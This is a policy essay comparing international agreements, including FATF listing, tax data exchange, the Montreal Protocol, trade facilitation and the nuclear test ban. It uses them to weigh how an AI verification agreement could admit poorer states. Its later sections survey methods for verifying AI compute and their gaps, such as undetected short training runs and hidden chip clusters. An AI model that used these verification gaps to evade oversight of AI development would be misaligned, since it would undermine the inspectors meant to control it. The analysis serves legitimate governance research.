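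They also estimate that listing reduced capital inflows by about 2.5% of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies and 1.2% in advanced ones. For bank inflows, the figures were 2.1% and 0.9%. The same public warning therefore seems to reduce inflows to poorer countries about twice as much, relative to the size of their economies.

Different methods may explain part of the gap between the two studies. Lagarda and Verastegui removed shocks that hit all countries in the same quarter, while Kida and Paetzold removed shocks common to a whole year and used other variables to account for the rest. Earlier research was no more consistent, according to Kida and Paetzold's review. Kudrle (2009) found little systematic effect on bank flows in 38 tax havens. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2016) examined 126 countries and found more money leaving but no consistent fall in money arriving.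 Collin, Cook and Soramaki (2016) counted payment messages between banks and found 7% to 10% fewer payments going to listed countries. In Morse's sample of 39 countries, ten of which were listed, bank inflows fell by 15% to 16%.

Most of this evidence suggests that a listing costs a developing country money, but the estimates differ by a factor of three or more, and quoting 7.6% alone gives only the high end. None of the estimates include money that moves into informal channels. They also can't show whether money laundering fell afterwards, and Lagarda and Verastegui say explicitly that their results do not address this. Morse measured the adoption of new laws against terrorist financing, which is some evidence of compliance, but a government can pass a law and not use it.

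### Who gets listed

FATF's June 2026 list, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), names 22 jurisdictions. The table sorts them by the World Bank's July 2025 income groups and leaves out Venezuela, which the Bank had not classified.

| Income group | Economies in group | On the grey list | Share listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 25 | 4 | 16% |
| Lower-middle | 50 | 11 | 22% |
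| Upper-middle | 54 | 2 | 4% |
| High | 87 | 4 | 5% |

An economy in the two poorer groups was therefore nearly five times as likely to be on the list as one in the two richer groups. These are small numbers from a single date. Kyckr's *FATF Grey List 2025*, a blog post from a compliance-data company, found that low- and middle-income countries made up 80.5% of those listed between 2020 and 2025, compared with about 60% of the world's economies. Kyckr also found middle-income countries somewhat more likely to be listed than low-income ones, and suggests that they are more exposed to global financial flows. In June 2026, only the lower-middle-income group was more likely to be listed than the low-income group. The two middle-income groups together had 13 of 104 economies on the list, or 12.5%, a lower share than the low-income group.

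Poor countries may be listed more often because their controls are weaker, so a higher listing rate does not by itself show unfair treatment. *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments* (2024), a paper for a conference at the Central Bank of The Bahamas, argues that the assessments themselves are skewed. It reports that large, wealthy countries with white majorities receive better ratings than others on the FATF's 40 technical and 11 effectiveness measures. The Bahamas was on the grey list from 2018 to 2020, so it has an interest in the question, but that is no reason to dismiss the pattern. Proving bias, however, would require an independent measure of how much laundering each country permits, and no reliable one exists because launderers hide what they do.

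Nearly all the action plans in the FATF statement require more investigations and prosecutions for money laundering, or closer supervision of businesses such as casinos, estate agents and lawyers. A rich country can hire people to do this, but Haiti, listed since 2021, has to identify the real owners of companies and trace criminal assets during a security crisis that the FATF acknowledges. All of Haiti's deadlines have passed. RUSI argues that evaluating every country by the same method puts low-income countries at a clear disadvantage and can draw them away from their own priorities.

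Poor countries can nevertheless meet the standard. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026), in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, reported for Reuters that in October 2026 the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from its grey list and warned Vietnam about slow reform. Côte d'Ivoire needed two years, slightly less than Monaco, one of the richest places in the world, while the Congo needed four. National income affects how hard the work is, but political will and the length of the action plan matter too.

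### The change of October 2024

The FATF has accepted part of the complaint. In October 2024 it announced new criteria meant to relieve the least developed countries, a UN category of mostly low-income states, and to focus on greater risks to the financial system (FATF, 2024). It will prioritize reviewing its own members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries with financial assets above $10 billion. It will exclude the least developed countries unless it agrees that they pose a significant risk, and any it does review can have two years to make progress before being listed, instead of the usual one. The FATF expected the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries on the list in the next cycle.

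If the FATF can drop half of these listings and still protect the financial system, many listings under the old criteria were not strictly necessary for that purpose. The forecast does not show that the founders wanted to harm poor countries. They may have written one rule for everybody and noticed its effects only later. Easing the rule for the weakest countries does not require any rich country to do better. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute, quoted in *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), said the FATF should also apply higher standards to the financial centres that still help illicit money move around the world.

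It is too early to see the effect of the FATF's new criteria, which apply only to the round of assessments that began in late 2025. Eight of the 22 jurisdictions on the June 2026 list joined it after October 2024: Laos, Nepal, Bolivia, the British Virgin Islands, Kuwait, Papua New Guinea, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Iraq. None was a low-income country, though Laos and Nepal were among the least developed. The FATF applied the old criteria to all eight. The new round will last nearly six years, so the first useful comparison will come towards the end of the decade.

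### Tax data and the price of receiving it

A wealthy resident of Kenya can keep money in a Swiss bank without telling the Kenyan tax authority. Automatic exchange of tax information addresses this problem. Under the Common Reporting Standard, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in 2014, the Swiss bank finds out where the account holder is resident for tax purposes and reports the balance and income to the Swiss authorities. They pass the information to that country once a year if the two countries have an exchange relationship. Exchanges began in 2017. In 2022 governments sent each other information on about 123 million accounts holding nearly €12 trillion.

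The data seem useful. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020) used international banking statistics to estimate that deposits held in offshore centres by residents of other countries fell by 11.5% after the standard took effect. The study could not measure how much of that money its owners then declared at home. Some of it appears to have moved to the United States, which does not take part in the standard.

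Before a government receives any data, it must join a multilateral tax convention and sign an agreement between tax authorities. It must also pass a law that makes its own banks collect and report the same information about foreigners, and set up a secure electronic link. Experts from the Global Forum, the body that monitors the system, then assess whether the tax authority can keep data confidential, looking at its laws, computer security, control over staff access and penalties for leaks. Even after a country passes, data flow only between governments that have each named the other as a partner, although participants are expected to accept every partner that meets the standard.

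This list reflects two conditions, that a recipient can keep the data safe (confidentiality) and that it will send data back (reciprocity). Low-income countries may find both hard to meet, and none was among the roughly 100 jurisdictions that had begun exchanging data by the end of 2020. The African participants were Ghana, Mauritius, Nigeria, the Seychelles and South Africa. Rwanda and Uganda, both low-income countries, later committed to joining, so some low-income countries may now receive data, but at most very few of the roughly 25.

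The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, and other critics propose that poorer countries should receive data for some years without having to send any. Few German or American taxpayers hide money in Malawian banks, so reports from Malawi would be of little use. To produce them, Malawi would have to write a law and train and supervise its banks, using officials who could otherwise collect taxes. The data it received in the meantime could bring in the money to pay for this. In 2021 a UN panel on financial integrity, FACTI, also called for an end to imbalances in how countries share tax information.

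Some countries already send data without receiving any. Places with no income tax, such as the Cayman Islands and Bermuda, ask for none in return. Countries that fail the confidentiality assessment may also receive nothing. In 2019 Switzerland received data from Romania, Cyprus and Costa Rica, among others, but sent them none because their safeguards were inadequate. The technology and the legal texts can therefore handle one-way exchange. The obstacle to letting poor countries receive data without sending any is that the governments that would supply it have not agreed.

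The confidentiality requirement is much easier to defend. In a country with weak courts and frequent kidnappings, a leaked list of people with foreign bank accounts could get someone killed. A leak would also discourage every other participant from sharing data. In July 2019 hackers stole records on about five million people from the tax agency of Bulgaria, a country of seven million, and other governments stopped sending it data. Because Bulgaria is a member of the European Union, their response helps to answer the charge that the requirement exists only to keep out poorer states.

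The argument for reciprocity is that banks in the sending country pay to collect the data, and their governments can more easily justify this cost at home if they get data in return. Dishonest account holders could also move their money to any country that was permanently exempt from reporting. That risk is real if the exempt country is a financial centre, but remote if its banks have few foreign customers. A rule could therefore end the exemption once foreign deposits passed a set amount, much as the revised protocol for small quantities of nuclear material ends when a state decides to build a facility.

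By the test drawn from trade law, the confidentiality condition serves its purpose even when it excludes a country, but immediate reciprocity serves its purpose only for countries whose banks attract foreign money. The members' treatment of the United States further weakens the case for reciprocity. Under a 2010 law, the United States obtains data from foreign banks by threatening them with a 30% tax on payments from America, and it sends back much less data than it receives. The other governments accepted this arrangement for the world's largest economy but have not offered comparable terms to the poorest countries.

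Nobody knows how well a non-reciprocal period would work, since no group of low-income countries has had one. It might bring in a lot of extra tax, or the data might go unused because the tax office has no staff to match foreign names against its own files. A trial would answer much of the question at little risk. It would send data for a few years to the countries that meet the confidentiality test, then compare their revenue with that of similar countries outside the scheme. An AI agreement that shared sensitive inspection results would face a similar choice, and it too could require secure handling without requiring each recipient to supply inspection data in return.

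### The UN tax convention

Complaints about tax data, and more broadly about rules written at the OECD, helped start negotiations at the United Nations. In November 2023 a committee of the General Assembly voted 125 to 48, with nine abstentions, to begin work on a framework convention on international tax cooperation. Nigeria had proposed the resolution on behalf of the African states. Most of the votes against came from rich countries, many of which said a new forum would duplicate existing work.

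In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted terms of reference by 119 votes to 9, with 43 abstentions. The terms call for commitments on subjects including the taxation of very wealthy people and the exchange of information. Negotiators are also drafting two protocols, one on taxing cross-border services and one on tax disputes. The United States left the talks at the first organisational meeting in February 2025. As of December 2026, the remaining governments were due to submit their texts to the Assembly in late 2027.

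The UN process gives every state a vote without first testing its tax office, which answers the objection about who writes the rules. But a vote cannot force a country that holds foreign accounts to share the data. If the main financial centres stay outside the convention, or sign it but keep the reciprocity condition in their own agreements, a low-income country could help write the new rules and still not learn what its residents keep abroad.

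## Agreements that admitted states first and built capacity afterwards

A government must show that it can protect tax data before it receives any, and few low-income countries have done so. Under several other agreements, a state joins as it is, and the other members then give it time, money or equipment. The records of these agreements help to show whether a capacity test before entry is necessary. The best-documented cases deal with customs procedures, nuclear explosions and chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

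### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), is open to any state, and every UN member has joined. CFCs were once standard in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, but they destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that screens out most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation.

Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year got a later schedule for phasing them out. They had to freeze their use in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and end it by 2010. The interim limits let other members see, well before 2010, whether a government was falling behind. The Australian Meteorological and Oceanographic Society's *Rogue CFC-11 emissions from eastern China* (2020) dates the ban on CFC-11, which was used mainly to make foam, to 1996 in developed countries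 and 2010 worldwide.

China and India stayed out at first. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals, and both countries joined within two years. The treaty could hardly have succeeded without two such large future markets, so China and India had more power to bargain over its terms than a small country would have had.

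Rich members pay into the Multilateral Fund according to an agreed scale, and a committee with equal numbers from developed and developing countries approves the projects. Every three years, according to the Fund, a technical panel assesses what developing countries need in order to comply, and the parties then decide how much to contribute. The Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that it has granted $4.5 billion for 10,584 projects in 144 countries. That averages about $425,000 per project.

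IISD's *Ozone Cultivates Synergies to Tackle Environmental Challenges* reports that the Multilateral Fund's budget for 2024–2026 is just under $1 billion, the largest so far. New contributions of $175.2 million a year make up a little over half of it, and most of the rest comes from the previous three years, according to the decision published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. In 2025 the fund's committee approved 286 projects worth $138.2 million, according to the Multilateral Fund. The parties were due to settle the 2027–2029 amount in November 2026, after preparatory talks described in IISD (2026).

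The treaty also lets a developing country notify the other parties if it has done what it can but cannot comply because the help donors promised was inadequate. They cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met and considered the matter. Parties may not trade in CFCs with states that refuse to join. Some governments may therefore have joined to avoid the trade ban, much as Gruber would predict, but any of them could escape it by signing, without having to pass a test.

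Atmospheric measurements can be used to check whether members kept their promises. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reports that worldwide emissions of CFC-11 fell from a peak of about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s to about 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012. Most of this fall came before 2002, when developing countries had barely begun to cut, so it mainly reflects cuts by richer members. The concentrations of two other important CFCs are better evidence of what developing countries did. By the 2010s they were falling at close to the fastest rate that natural destruction allows, which would be hard to explain if anyone were still making much of either.

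The later schedule created an opportunity for smuggling. In the 1990s smugglers bought CFCs from countries that could still legally make them and sold them in the United States and Europe, where supplies were running out. An agreement that gives its members different deadlines for a ban creates this opportunity until the last deadline passes.

Members are now cutting hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products but warm the climate. According to a briefing from the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA, 2025), 14 of 122 countries with usable data reported consuming more than their baseline, the past level from which they must cut. Some figures are from 2023, before the first limits applied, so not every excess was a violation. But eight of the 14 already had approved plans, so help with planning did not guarantee that countries stayed within their baseline.

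### CFC-11 from eastern China

The most serious known breach of the CFC ban came from a country with a large chemical industry and a capable government. The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors to search for secret factories, so it relies on members to report their own production. By 2006, reported production of CFC-11 was close to zero. Old foam would keep releasing some CFC-11, but these emissions should have declined each year.

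Montzka and colleagues, many of them at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, measured CFC-11 at remote sites around the world. From 2002 to 2012 its concentration fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year. By 2015–2017 the decline had slowed to about 1.0 part per trillion a year. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres grew by half over the same period, which pointed to a new source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels began to rise and fall with those of industrial chemicals typical of eastern Asia, which they had not done before 2013.

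In a simple model of the atmosphere, these changes implied extra emissions of 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. More detailed simulations suggested that unusual air movements might account for up to half of this. Montzka and colleagues also considered whether the gas could be coming from old buildings. Demolition would have raised emissions first in the countries that used the most CFC-11 in the 1970s, yet American emissions were falling. Leaks from old products could explain the extra emissions only if they had doubled as a share of the remaining stock in 15 years. Unreported new production was the more likely explanation.

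*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) located the source of the rise in CFC-11 emissions by combining measurements from a global network with models that trace polluted air back to its origin. The most important stations were Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which are often downwind of China. At least 40–60% of the global increase came from eastern China, mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The campaign group EIA had already found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by Chinese foam makers in its own 2018 inquiry, according to its *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*.

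If the worldwide increase was 13,000 tonnes a year, about 5,000 to 8,000 tonnes came from eastern China and the source of a similar amount was unknown. Stations that can trace emissions to a region are concentrated in North America, Europe, East Asia and Australia. Few can detect emissions from much of Africa, South America, India or western China. The global estimate was uncertain by 5,000 tonnes, so a new source of a few thousand tonnes might have gone unnoticed anywhere without a station downwind.

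The violation ended fairly soon after scientists exposed it. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, below the level of about 7,000 before the increase began, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021). The other parties imposed no trade penalty on China. Publicity, followed by Chinese inspections, seems to have been enough, though the timing alone cannot prove it.

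Defenders of entry requirements can fairly point out that open membership did not prevent a large breach, and that illegal producers had escaped local regulators for years. But China would surely have passed a reasonable test of capacity when it joined in 1991, and the violation began more than twenty years later. People outside the country uncovered it through continuous measurement. Better station coverage would have revealed it sooner and left fewer members dependent on what a few well-placed laboratories happened to record.

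### Customs reform at a member's own pace

The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, which took effect in 2017, aims to shorten waits at the border. For example, it requires members to publish their fees and to process documents before goods arrive. Rich members had to apply all of it from the start, but each developing member could sort the provisions into categories for itself.

| Category | When the duty begins |
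| --- | --- |
| A | When the agreement takes effect, or a year later for a least developed country |
| B | On a later date that the member sets |
| C | On a later date, and after the member has received help |

A member that needs longer can automatically get a first extension of up to eighteen months for most developing countries and up to three years for the least developed. If it still lacks the capacity after that, it need not carry out the provision until it does have it. The agreement therefore makes a poor member's duty conditional on its ability, a step the food-safety rules only encourage rich members to consider.

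By February 2026, 162 of the WTO's 166 members had ratified the Trade Facilitation Agreement, according to Freight News' *Members advance work on 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement* (2026). Developing and least developed members had by then committed to apply 83.7% of the agreement's provisions, compared with 100% for rich members and 87.4% for the membership as a whole. The overall figure had reached 89% by a later meeting, where the WTO also reported that 23 members had carried out around 160 measures early (Freight News' *Members discuss proposals under 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement*).

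Members differ widely from the average. In the WTO database (WTO (2026)), one least developed country has a rate of 58.8% and its last category C duties are due in December 2029, while another member's schedule runs until December 2040. Members had asked for 364 extensions by February, three-quarters of them for category C measures. World Trade Scanner's *WTO Members Begin Preparations for 2026 Trade Facilitation Review* reports that the hardest measures include a "single window", one place where a trader can submit every document. It requires several ministries to share a computer system, which rich countries have found difficult too.

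These rates are based on what governments tell the WTO. They count duties whose starting date has arrived, and no on-site check is required. UNCTAD's *Status and Outlook for National Trade Facilitation Committees* (2026) compares the official record with the agency's own assessments of 26 developing and least developed countries. In 77% of the cases, the assessments showed less progress than the government had notified, which the report presents as evidence that implementation is less advanced than governments claim. UNCTAD's standard may be stricter than the one officials used, and the 26 countries may not be typical. Still, a gap that common means that the 83.7% is a better measure of schedules than of what happens at the border.

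Help is also less certain under the Trade Facilitation Agreement than under the Montreal Protocol. The trade agreement has no fund to which rich members must contribute on a fixed scale, so countries depend largely on what individual donors offer. The WTO's own assistance facility is small, and in 2025 it trained just over 80 people from 14 developing members, 13 of them least developed (TFAF, 2026). The large share of extension requests in category C suggests that help often arrives late. But members also placed their hardest reforms in that category, so the figures don't show how much of the delay is due to slow donors and how much to the difficulty of the reforms.

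The Paris Agreement on climate change lets a developing country decide whether it needs flexibility in the scope, frequency and detail of its emissions reports. The country must name the weakness that makes flexibility necessary and estimate when it will fix the problem, but expert reviewers may not dispute its need for flexibility. The least developed countries and small island states may also choose when to report. The first reports in this format were due at the end of 2024, and dozens of governments missed the deadline. A country can remain in good standing while others know rather little about its emissions, which seems tolerable for a state that emits very little but much less so for a large emitter.

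### Shared evidence about nuclear explosions

The ozone and customs agreements gave poorer members more time to meet their own obligations. The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), which bans all nuclear explosions and which any state may sign, also helps them check other members' compliance. It gives parties an equal right to verification "irrespective of their technical and financial capabilities", and the same duty to accept it.

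A shared network makes this right usable. When complete, it will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The stations detect tremors in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, or airborne radioactive particles and gases. By the end of 2025, 293 stations met the required specifications, according to *Annual Report 2025* (2026) from the CTBTO, the organisation in Vienna that is preparing for the treaty. Its staff analyse the readings and send the raw data and the results to any signatory that has set up access. A government can learn the place, time, depth and magnitude of a suspected explosion within hours.

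With access to the network, a state without seismologists or satellites can have its own analysts look at the same signals as a great power, rather than take that power's word that a rival has tested a bomb. The organisation gives these analysts software and training and, in poorer countries, installs the computers. CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative* describes its programme, begun in 2022, for countries that make little use of the data. By the end of 2025 the programme had helped 17 states to set up or revive a national data centre and given equipment to 19. One of the new centres is in Somalia, which had no nuclear safeguards agreement in force at the time. Yemen, Djibouti and the Solomon Islands were among the states that received equipment in 2025.

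CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) reports that about 2,000 people in 153 signatory states had access to the data in the summer of 2025, while 34 signatories had none. More than 12,700 technical staff and station operators have been trained since 1999. The access figures count people with permission to use the data, and some governments with access make little use of it. Even so, four-fifths of the signatories can examine the evidence, which would be impossible if each had to build its own network first.

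The organisation's budget for 2025 was $139.31 million, or about $745,000 per signatory, although richer members pay far more than poorer ones. The organisation has cost about $3.1 billion since 1997, and around 80% of that went on verification. It pays to run most stations. The main exception is a supporting network of earthquake stations, whose hosts must meet most of the cost. According to the annual report, this has been a significant challenge for developing countries. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have helped to pay, and in 2025 engineers got two Indonesian stations running again. When a poor host cannot afford repairs, every other member loses data, so the money saved by making hosts pay was probably not worth it.

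The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. Twenty-two stations recorded the first, in 2006, and analysts could narrow its location to 880 square kilometres. Data from 189 stations narrowed the location of the much larger 2017 test to 109 square kilometres. The improvement came partly from the larger explosion and partly from the additional stations, many of them in countries that could not have afforded one alone.

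States can join the treaty and have equal access to its data whatever their technical capacity, but capacity helps determine who sits on the executive council, which decides whether to send inspectors. At least a third of each region's seats go to states chosen for their nuclear capabilities, and the criteria can include monitoring stations, expertise and contributions to the budget. One seat per region rotates in alphabetical order, and the rest are filled by rotation or election. Any party could ask for an inspection, but at least 30 council members would have to vote for it.

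None of these inspection powers exists yet, because the treaty is not in force. By July 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it (CTBTO, 2026). But it cannot take effect until all 44 listed states that had nuclear reactors in the 1990s have ratified it. Nine have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. All nine run nuclear facilities, and several have some of the world's most advanced nuclear programmes. The rule was meant to guarantee that every technically important state takes part, but it has let any one of them hold up the treaty for thirty years, even though dozens of poor states have ratified it.

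A dispute in 2026 showed the limits of shared evidence without inspections. In February the United States accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, 2026). Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban organisation, first replied that its monitoring network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time (CTBTO, 2026). Eleven days later he added that it had recorded two very small tremors, twelve seconds apart. His second statement explains that the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Both tremors were far below that level, and the data alone could not settle their cause (CTBTO, 2026).

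China denied the accusation. According to a briefing from the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2026), the organisation could not pursue the claim further without the treaty's inspection and clarification procedures. A government in Africa could see from the shared data that the American claim was unproven, but it had no access to any other American intelligence and no way to send anyone to inspect. Below 500 tonnes, states with their own satellites and sensors still have a large advantage.

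### Why the members could afford to wait

The Montreal Protocol was never tried with an entry test, so there is no direct comparison. Late compliance is also easier to tolerate under some agreements than others. The subject matter made it easiest to tolerate in customs, because a country that clears goods faster gains even if its neighbours do nothing, and a slow one mainly harms its own traders. Importers also notice delays immediately. Countries therefore have little temptation to cheat and not much to hide.

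Giving up CFCs was harder, because it cost money and the whole world shared the benefit. But substitutes existed for most uses, and the Fund paid developing countries to adopt them. Without that money, China and India might have stayed out of the agreement and kept building CFC factories. This suggests that open entry succeeded partly because rich members paid for it, and we could not expect the same result from an agreement that had open entry but no similar fund.

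How quickly a violation does damage also matters. The extra CFC-11 slowed the ozone layer's recovery, but emissions fell again after a few years and the delay was probably short. In this case, the first publication about the increase came five years after it began, and the parties could still correct most of the problem.

The shorter a violation is, the less likely monitoring is to expose it in time. Suppose that monitoring has a 20% chance each year of exposing a violation. If illegal factories must run for five years to do serious damage, the chance of exposing them in that time is 67%. For a forbidden AI training run that takes six months, the chance of exposure before it finishes is about 11%. Monitoring that deters a slow violation can therefore be nearly useless against a fast one, and if the finished system is dangerous, finding out afterwards may not help.

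Physical evidence also reached other countries without the violator's cooperation. Stations in South Korea and Japan detected CFC-11 carried by the wind, and seismic stations around the world recorded North Korea's nuclear tests. Illegal AI training produces no obvious physical trace that a foreign station could detect, so members of an AI agreement would depend far more on access to buildings, equipment and records inside the state. That makes it riskier to admit a state with large data centres on a promise that inspections will be arranged later.

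### Which duties can wait

The test-ban treaty handles this risk better than the Montreal Protocol because it does not postpone the ban itself. Once in force, it would forbid nuclear explosions in Yemen and the United States from the same day. Only Yemen's ability to analyse the evidence would come later, and the other members do not need that ability to check Yemen's compliance. The Montreal Protocol let developing countries keep making CFCs for years after rich ones had stopped. An AI agreement could not allow such a delay for dangerous training runs.

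The Montreal clause on inadequate help would need changing for the same reason. It is fair to spare a country proceedings over refrigerators when donors have failed to pay for new machinery. But if the same excuse covered an unsupervised AI data centre, a host state could keep running it because a grant had not arrived. A shortage of money should delay only the state's access to more chips, not the ban or outside inspection. Money and training cannot fix a state's refusal to admit inspectors.

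Under this arrangement, the poorer state would suffer if assistance came late. It might wait years for chips because nobody had paid to train its regulators. The agreement could then be formally open to poorer states but exclude them in practice. A partial remedy, modelled on the Multilateral Fund, would be to have technical experts estimate every three years what the waiting states needed, and to require rich members to contribute on an agreed scale. Everyone could then at least see whether a state was still waiting because it had done too little or because the donors had.

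## Design studies of AI verification: what each state would have to be able to do

Whether a state could accept inspection from the day it joined depends on what AI inspectors would require of it. No AI inspectorate exists yet, so the best evidence comes from a small technical literature on how one might work. Most of it was written with the United States and China in mind, and it seldom discusses what states such as Ghana or Bolivia would have to do, but the proposed designs imply many of the requirements.

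### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker and colleagues split each of their two verification goals into two parts. To confirm that a declared use complies, inspectors need to know that the company did what it declared and that the rules allow it. To confirm that there is no undeclared use, they must account for the rest of the chips' time in known data centres and rule out the existence of undeclared data centres.

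Suppose a company declares that it used 5,000 chips in March to train a weather model. Inspectors would want to know that it really was a weather model, that the agreement permits one, that the chips did nothing else that month, and that the company has no other large cluster. The system is about as reliable as its weakest check, because a government that wanted to cheat would look for it.

Most of the verification work takes place inside known data centres, so a state without any has no part in it. Ruling out undeclared data centres is the only check that applies to every country.

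### Six layers of evidence

After a literature review and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Inspectors would attempt all the same checks in each layer, using different methods, so they would still have other layers to rely on if one failed.

One layer relies on features built into the chips. A chip can be designed to run only approved system software and to sign a record of its work so that any alteration can be detected. This could eventually give the most precise evidence. But inspectors would have to trust hardware that a rival country may have designed or made, and owners might have to replace insecure chips. Replacing four million NVIDIA H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

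Two more layers use separate devices. Network taps would record a sample of the data passing between chips, and analog sensors would measure signals such as the chips' power use. Inspectors would compare these readings with the company's declaration and rerun short parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. Owners could add such devices to existing chips, although the strongest taps would require new designs for the equipment around the chip.

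The last three layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They rely on secrets being hard to keep in a large group. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. These layers will become less effective as AI takes over more of the development work and fewer people know what a project is doing.

### What inspectors could use in 2026

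Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. Baker and colleagues do not expect the verification layers based on chips and devices to withstand such a government until researchers have made much more progress.

In the meantime, inspectors can check chips in person. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which each country lists its AI data centres, inspectors visit to check a random sample of the chips, and cameras show whether any chips are removed. They thought a chip registry was feasible within a year. In late 2024, they estimated that secure location checks built into chips were at least two years away, and that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing hardware would take one to three years.

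A poor state can accept such visits without much engineering skill, but they are intrusive. If secure chips do become available, countries that can afford them may need fewer visits, while countries with older hardware still receive inspectors.

Research published in 2026 has made progress on several of the missing parts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the data crossing a data centre's link to the outside world. Inspectors could use this record as raw evidence of undeclared work in a known data centre, but the method does not address hidden chips or data centres. *OVIG* (2026) checks a training run by repeating parts of it and comparing the gradients, the numerical corrections a model receives as it learns. It allows for the small differences that arise when the same training runs on different hardware. Cryptographic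 proofs could give stronger guarantees, but according to *OVIG* they still require too much computation for routine use on large models.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method for proving which model produced a particular answer. The method checks samples instead of producing a full proof, which cuts the time from minutes to milliseconds. The paper reports tests on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, a language model far smaller than today's leading systems.

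Simpler checks may come into use sooner through export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses inspecting data centres remotely by video and comparing a buyer's declared use of chips with its normal business. It presents export enforcement as a chance to test methods for a later international agreement. A buyer's government would need little technical skill to cooperate, but the exporting country would gain the inspection experience.

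Finding undeclared chips remains the largest gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the measures in eight proposals and finds that they focus mostly on controlling chips already under supervision. It cites the research group Epoch AI, which had identified facilities housing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It used public sources and looked only for large facilities, so governments with access to sales records should be able to do better.

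No government can yet prove to a distrustful rival exactly what all its chips have computed. If an agreement's founders made such proof a condition of entry, they could not meet it themselves. They could reasonably ask a new member for a truthful list of its chips, a law that lets inspectors in, and cooperation with the verification methods that already work.

### Duties for three kinds of state

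The table sorts the main duties by who could carry them out in late 2026. "Home" means the state itself, and "pooled" means a shared international inspectorate. "Not yet" means that nobody has a method reliable enough to convince a distrustful government.

| Duty | Hosts frontier data centres | Hosts a few thousand chips | Hosts no large-scale compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declare data centres and chips | Home | Home | Home: declare that there are none |
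| Give inspectors a legal right of entry | Home | Home | Home |
| Report large chip imports and planned data centres | Home | Home | Home |
| Penalise companies that break the rules | Home | Home | Home, though rarely needed |
| Count chips and check cameras | Pooled | Pooled | Pooled: an occasional visit |
| Interview staff and receive whistleblowers' reports | Pooled, with protection under home law | Pooled, with protection under home law | Pooled, if a suspicion arises |
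| Supervise companies between inspections | Home | Home or pooled | Nothing to supervise |
| Prove exactly what the chips computed without exposing secrets | Not yet | Not yet | Nothing to prove |
| Rule out every undeclared site | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |

A state with no large-scale compute could meet its domestic duties with a short law and an official responsible for chip imports. Even with a larger ministry, it could not prove on its own that nobody has hidden a cluster in its territory. Much of the evidence would come from abroad. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow new chips from there to their destinations. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that if inspectors did this reliably, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. A complete record of where the chips went would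 then be the best evidence that a state such as Malawi has no large cluster.

A capacity test makes sense for states that host frontier data centres, because each needs a regulator that can monitor its companies between inspections. However, most of these states today are rich enough to pass the test.

A state with a few thousand chips is the difficult case because it has enough hardware to matter, but perhaps only one data centre and no specialists. A shared inspectorate could do most of the technical supervision, leaving the government to impose penalties. But Baker and colleagues suggest that a host government may reasonably be expected to notice a violation on its territory sooner than international inspectors would, and that its failure to report one could indicate complicity. This is reasonable for a government with a well-staffed regulator, but a government without one could appear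 complicit in a violation it didn't know about. If the inspectorate supervises a site at the government's request, a missed violation should count against the inspectorate first.

### How a state comes to have something to verify

A country can move from one column of the table to another within a few years. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that researchers had too quickly treated the Global South as marginal. Countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could build supercomputers or host data centres where foreign companies train advanced models, which would make their domestic rules matter worldwide.

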